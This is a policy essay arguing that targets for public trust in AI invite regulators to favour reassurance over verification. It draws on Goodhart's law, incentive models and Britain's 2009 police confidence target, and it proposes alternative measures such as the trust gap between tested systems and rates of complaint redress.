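A regulator ordered to raise a trust score can make products more reliable, or it can tell people that the products are already reliable. Telling people is usually quicker. This may be especially easy with AI, because trust in AI depends on many things besides how well it works. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research from several countries, people tend to trust AI more if they are familiar with it, can see an explanation of what it does, or are trusting in general. A regulator can make people more familiar with AI without reducing any system's error rate.

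### Measures that become targets

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is meant to measure.

Both are sayings, and neither always holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong one, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure has extreme errors. Suppose a minister compares 100 policies and picks the one with the best trust score. If every score is within a few points of what the systems deserve,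 the minister will pick a decent policy. But if a few advertising campaigns can add 30 points without improving the systems, the minister will probably pick one of those. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the measure's errors are unrelated to the goal, and still find that frequent extreme errors can make over-optimising harmful.

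*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how a target distorts work inside an organisation when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Its leading example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and good writing, and one teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers.

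In the model, the employee receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results, and chooses how to divide their effort among tasks. If an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of another, a bigger bonus for one task leads the employee to spend less time on the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can therefore be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure one task well. The bonus should be smaller when the competing tasks are harder to measure.

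A survey can easily measure trust, but the quality of an inspection is hard to judge from outside. The model therefore implies that staff should get little or no reward for raising the trust score. However, a fixed wage works only if staff will do a reasonable job without a bonus. The conflict between raising trust and inspecting well also shrinks when one activity serves both purposes, as writing a clear test report might.

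### An agency with ten units to spend

Suppose an agency has 10 units of budget. Each unit spent on reassurance adds 2 points to this year's trust score, and each unit spent on verification adds 0.5. If ministers judge the agency on this year's score, its best choice is to spend everything on reassurance and gain 20 points. Spending everything on verification would gain only 5. A director who believes in verification loses 1.5 points for every unit moved to it from reassurance.

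Testing can also lower trust by exposing faults. If each unit of verification lowers trust by 1 point, the agency that spends its whole budget on testing ends the year 5 points down and looks 25 points worse than an agency that only advertised.

The comparison changes if ministers wait ten years. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a hidden fault causes a scandal without verification, and that 10 units of verification reduce this to 2%. The first scandal cuts trust by 40 points, later ones do no further damage, and the original gains last. Over ten years, the chance of a scandal is 65% without verification (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 18% with it (1 − 0.98¹⁰). On average, trust in the agency that reassured people ends about 6 points below where it started (20 − 0.65 × 40), and trust in the one that tested ends about 2 points below.

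| What ministers judge | Everything on reassurance | Everything on verification |
|---|---|---|
| This year's score | +20 | +5 |
| This year's score, if testing exposes faults | +20 | −5 |
| Average score after ten years, allowing for scandals | −6 | −2 |
| This year's score plus 2 points per unit of verification | +20 | +25 |

The result depends on how far a scandal would lower trust. Choosing verification means giving up an immediate 15-point gain in trust. Over one year, verification lowers the chance of a scandal by only 8 percentage points, so a scandal would have to lower trust by more than 187 points to make verification worthwhile, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Over ten years, a drop of 33 points would be enough. Confidence in vaccine safety fell by more than that in the Philippines around the Dengvaxia affair.

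If a scandal lowers trust by 40 points, testing overtakes reassurance only in the seventh year. Few ministers keep one job that long, and a director who leaves after three years gets the credit for the campaign, while a successor has to deal with the scandal. A ten-year target therefore needs someone who will still be accountable for it in year ten.

Ministers could instead reward verification directly, as in the last row of the table. The agency will switch entirely from campaigning to testing, but only if each unit of verification earns more than 1.5 extra points, or 2.5 if testing exposes faults. Real agencies would shift more gradually, because the first advertisements and the first inspections usually achieve the most, but a token weight for testing in a long scorecard could still have no effect.

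Holmstrom and Milgrom point to two other remedies. An employer can restrict the tempting activity instead of paying more for the neglected one, so Parliament could require the agency to spend at least six of its ten units on testing. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. One office would handle publicity, and another would do the testing with a fixed budget and no trust target. The publicity office would need a duty to report the testers' results in full, because it would otherwise have no reason to mention the bad ones.

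### The police confidence target

Britain has tried a numerical trust target, though for the police rather than AI. In March 2009 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, scrapped all but one of the national targets for police in England and Wales. The Home Office's *Home Secretary challenges police to be answerable to the public* (2009) announced the remaining target, which was to raise the share of people confident that the police were dealing with the crime and disorder that mattered locally from about 45% to at least 60% by March 2012. Each force had its own target, based on answers to the British Crime Survey. Lincolnshire, which had the lowest score, had to rise from 38% to 58%.

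The police already knew of a cheap way to raise such a score. In June 2008, London's Metropolitan Police had delivered a newsletter to every household in three electoral wards, 17,117 in all. *Influencing trust and confidence in the Metropolitan Police* (Hohl, Bradford and Stanko, 2010) compared interviews from before and after the delivery with interviews in four wards that received no newsletters. The force paid for the study. Average confidence rose from 3.13 to 3.29 on a five-point scale in the newsletter wards and did not change significantly in the others.

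The newsletters most strengthened the belief that the police listened to local people and dealt with what mattered to them, which is close to what the national target would measure a year later. They had no measurable effect on the belief that officers treat people fairly. They also seem to have reduced the effect of bad news. Newspapers that month gave heavy coverage to teenage stabbings and allegations of racism in the force, and belief in the effectiveness of the police fell less than half as much where people had received a newsletter as where they had not.

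Improving service would have been a harder way to raise confidence by the same amount. In the study's statistical model, the newsletters raised confidence by about 0.12. People who had a satisfactory encounter with the police were no more confident than people who had none, while those who had an unsatisfactory one scored 0.97 lower. To match the newsletters, the police would have had to prevent bad encounters for about 12% of residents, although only 24% had any contact with the police in the past year. That estimate assumes that bad encounters cause low confidence, but some people may have judged their encounters harshly because they already disliked the police.

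The newsletters described real operations against problems that residents had raised, so they were not pure reassurance. A team that had done nothing would have had less to report. Hohl and colleagues insist that communication works when it accompanies action rather than replacing it. But they did not test a newsletter with no action behind it, and they warn that the police might exaggerate successes and leave out failures. They also interviewed people within weeks of delivery, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards.

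The national target lasted 15 months. The new home secretary, Theresa May, abolished it in June 2010 (Russell, 2010, *May ditches police pledges*). She said in the Home Office's *Home Secretary's speech on police bureaucracy* that she wanted officers "chasing criminals, not chasing targets", and gave them the single objective of cutting crime. That objective has a similar weakness if ministers judge it by recorded crime, because the police record it.

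The target's effect is hard to isolate. On a related question, overall confidence in the local police rose from 63% in the year to March 2006 to 72% in 2011, then kept rising without the target to 79% in 2016, according to *Public perceptions of policing*, a Home Office review (Hanway and Hambly, 2023). The Home Office's *Perceptions of crime, engagement with the police, authorities dealing with anti-social behaviour* (2011) reports that the share of people who saw a foot patrol at least once a month grew from 38% in 2006–07 to 55% in 2010–11. Forces may have sent out more patrols because patrols are visible, but these figures start more than two years before the target, and patrols can also deter crime.

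London's mayor set another target in 2013, a 20% rise in public confidence in the Metropolitan Police by March 2016. In *The Met and the outgoing Mayor's missed policing targets* (2016), the London Assembly expected the force to miss it by a significant margin. MOPAC, the mayor's policing office, had earlier reported that confidence in local policing had risen from 54.8% in 2008 to 63%. But in the year to June 2025, only 45% of Londoners thought the police were doing a good job locally, down from 69% in 2016, according to the think tank Policy Exchange's *A Long, Long Way To Go* (2025). Bradford and Jackson (2024), in *Trust in the police*, describe a steady decline across England and Wales during a decade of notorious police failures and misconduct, so it would be wrong to blame the target for the fall in London.

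The police record is good evidence for one part of the incentive argument, that publicity can raise a trust score cheaply. It contains no good evidence that police forces neglected investigations to pay for publicity, but the national target may have ended too soon for anyone to find out.

### Objections and replies

The budget example assumes that testing raises trust less than advertising does, which may be false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, cites polling in which Americans preferred that independent experts, rather than the companies or the government, evaluate AI systems. If people trust AI more when it has been tested, an agency with a trust target will test out of self-interest.

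But people can approve of testing without noticing how much of it takes place. Confidence in Britain's Food Standards Agency held up while its backlog of inspections grew, so a trust score would have given it little reason to catch up. Besides, ministers lose nothing by judging an agency on its testing if testing is the best way to win trust, because the trust will follow. If other methods win more trust, judging the agency on testing avoids rewarding reassurance instead.

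Distrust of reliable things does harm. Depositors' doubts alone can bring down a sound bank, and a hospital patient who refuses a good diagnostic tool may get a worse diagnosis. An agency that ignored trust could let such distrust spread. Jackson and Bradford wrote *What is trust and confidence in the police?* (2010) after May had dropped the target. They argue that confidence still matters because it secures the public's cooperation and compliance with the law.

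An overall score doesn't show where such losses occur. Suppose independent tests found that a tool missed 3% of tumours and doctors working without it missed 6%. A health agency that told patients this would raise trust in the tool, and it could not honestly have sent the same message if the tool had done badly. Such a message would reduce misplaced distrust without relying on reassurance. The earlier example of 100 services allowed for some general reassurance, but an agency should first have evidence that most systems are sound and their failures minor.

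A more practical objection is that most people will never read a test report. They have to go by signals, such as a certificate or a minister's word, so a government that refuses to supply any will leave them with rumours. Knowles and Richards made a similar point about the doctor's white coat. But some signals depend on test results, as a restaurant's hygiene rating does, and only some people need to notice when a signal has become worthless.

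*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work in a mathematical model of users, AI developers and regulators. Regulators receive funding only when people use AI, and enforcement costs them money. If users cannot tell a strict regulator from a lax one, funding does not depend on enforcement, so a regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules. Harsher penalties for developers do not help because regulators do not impose them.

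The outcome can change if users know the regulator's record and refuse to use AI when that record is bad. Suppose a regulator receives funding worth 10 when everyone uses AI, and enforcement costs 2. Once all developers comply, the regulator still gains by enforcing as long as more than 20% of users are willing to use AI under a good regulator but not under a bad one, even if the other users ignore regulation completely. Alalawi and colleagues also consider rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers, but that reward shrinks as developers improve. If each catch earned 10 and punishing the developer cost 2 on top of the cost of enforcement, the regulator would gain by enforcing only while more than a quarter of developers were unsafe, even if everyone used AI.

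Users can do some checking themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. A person who checks a system's first five answers and then a tenth of the next 95 makes about 15 checks in 100 uses. In the paper's model, safe and widely used AI emerges only when the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still manage an occasional check. Both models rest on simple assumptions about what people gain and how they learn, so they clarify the incentives but don't measure anyone's behaviour. They suggest that a government should make checking easier, which a campaign telling people not to worry would not do.

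Pursuing adoption may distort policy more than pursuing trust. Canada has a numerical target for business adoption but not for trust. A government can raise adoption by subsidising AI, building it into public services or making it the default, and people who distrust it will still count as users. In the Melbourne–KPMG surveys, use at work grew even as trust fell.

This objection is largely right, so abolishing a trust target would not be enough. As long as officials need more adoption, they will want more trust, whatever produces it, and a regulator whose budget depends on adoption has the bad incentive that Alalawi and colleagues describe. Adoption is a reasonable measure for tools whose buyers can see the results, since a factory will usually drop software that ruins its products. It is a poor measure for hiring software, because much of the harm from its errors falls on rejected applicants.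 Canada could keep its 60% goal but count only businesses whose high-stakes systems had passed an independent test. If 60% of businesses used high-stakes systems and a quarter of those businesses had systems that passed, the figure would be 15%.

### The gap in trust between good and bad systems

Officials can also game any measure that replaces a trust score. The best indicators are those that officials can improve most easily by doing the job properly. One candidate is how much more people trust systems that pass independent tests than systems that fail them. Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust is a laboratory version of this, but no official survey of trust in AI appears to measure this difference.

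Suppose an independent tester examines 100 consumer AI products, of which 50 pass and 50 fail. A polling company asks people about the products shortly before the results come out and again three months later.

| Share who trust the product | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products that passed | 58% | 62% | +4 |
| Products that failed | 55% | 35% | −20 |
| Gap | 3 | 27 | +24 |
| Average of all products | 56.5% | 48.5% | −8 |

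A government with a trust target would record a loss of 8 points, even though people have become much better at telling good products from bad ones. A campaign that instead added 10 points to trust in every product would have raised the average to 66.5% and left the gap in trust between good and bad products at 3 points.

With 1,000 answers about each group, chance could shift the gap in a single survey by about four points either way, so a rise from 3 to 27 would be unmistakable. Asking about the same products before and after matters more, because some products are popular for reasons unrelated to quality. If trust in individual products had a standard deviation of 10 points, a pollster who asked only afterwards about ten passes and ten failures could easily be off by nine points. A comparison group would also help, as in the newsletter experiment. Half the respondents could be people who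 had not yet seen the results.

The survey would be cheap, but testing 100 products at £50,000 each would cost £5 million, a little under half of Britain's AI assurance fund. An agency could cheat by choosing absurdly bad products for the failing group or by publicising only the failures it knew the pollster would ask about. Drawing the products at random and keeping the list secret would prevent both. The government should also publish the level of trust in each group, because a gap of 27 points could come from 30% trust in good products and 3% in bad ones, which would mean that most people were refusing good products. The method suits chatbots and apps that people know by name, but few people could say whether they trust the model their bank uses to set credit limits.

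### Tests, failures and complaints

A government could also report the share of AI systems in use that have been independently tested. The Food Standards Agency already publishes a similar figure for kitchens, the number of overdue inspections. US federal agencies, which already have to test high-impact AI, could report what share they have tested, although they would have done many of the tests themselves. Testing would be the main expense, and the main way to inflate the figure would be to leave systems off the register. A government with 400 tools that registers 100 and tests 75 can report 75%, when the true share is 19%. An auditor would have to search contracts for unregistered tools and give more weight to a system that decides a million benefit claims than to one that sorts an office's post.

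Publishing failures takes little staff time, but a named company may sue, and customers may abandon a product that its maker could have fixed in a week. Regulators have still published failures by American banks and British restaurants. For AI, Britain's AI Security Institute has published poor results without naming the models, and the Tony Blair Institute has proposed that departments publish what went wrong in their trials. The number of failures would be a bad target because an assessor can raise it by failing products for trivial faults or lower it by setting easy tests. It would be better to report the share of failed tests that the assessor published with the product's name, and how many deliberately faulty products its tests caught.

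The time from an incident to its disclosure is worth measuring because people can't adjust their trust to a failure they haven't heard about. Canada's strategy endorses incident reporting but does not require it. The Home Office's *Police Performance Framework* tracks a roughly similar measure for police, the median number of days between recording a crime and deciding its outcome. For AI, a median could hide the worst case. A company that disclosed nine trivial errors after two days each and a dangerous one after 200 would have a median of two days and an average of about 22. Companies could also make their disclosure times look shorter by avoiding discovering their own failures. A regulator could address both problems by counting from the first recorded harm, listing serious incidents separately and noting how many incidents outsiders found first. It would need investigators with access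 to companies' logs, which would probably cost more than the reporting itself.

Whether complaints lead to redress is the indicator closest to the people a system has harmed. The Home Office framework covers the number of complaints against the police, the share of allegations that lead to action and the average time to deal with them, but sets no targets for these. That seems wise, since a rise in complaints may mean worse policing or just that people find it easier to complain. The framework still aims to increase public confidence, but it also covers measures such as how quickly officers reach emergencies, and it includes extra measures partly to reduce "the risk of perverse incentives". This is a clear improvement on the single target of 2009, provided that ministers look at the other measures when confidence is high.

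Complaint figures for AI would need to come from staff who are independent of the organisation that made the decision. An organisation could improve its figures by hiding the complaints form, or by paying small sums to people with minor grievances. The remedy is to check a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone complained about them. Suppose an auditor re-examines 500 randomly chosen benefit claims that an AI system helped to reject and finds that 50 were wrongly rejected. If only five of those 50 people had received their money after complaining, the rate of redress is 10%, even if the department reports that it upheld most of the complaints it received.
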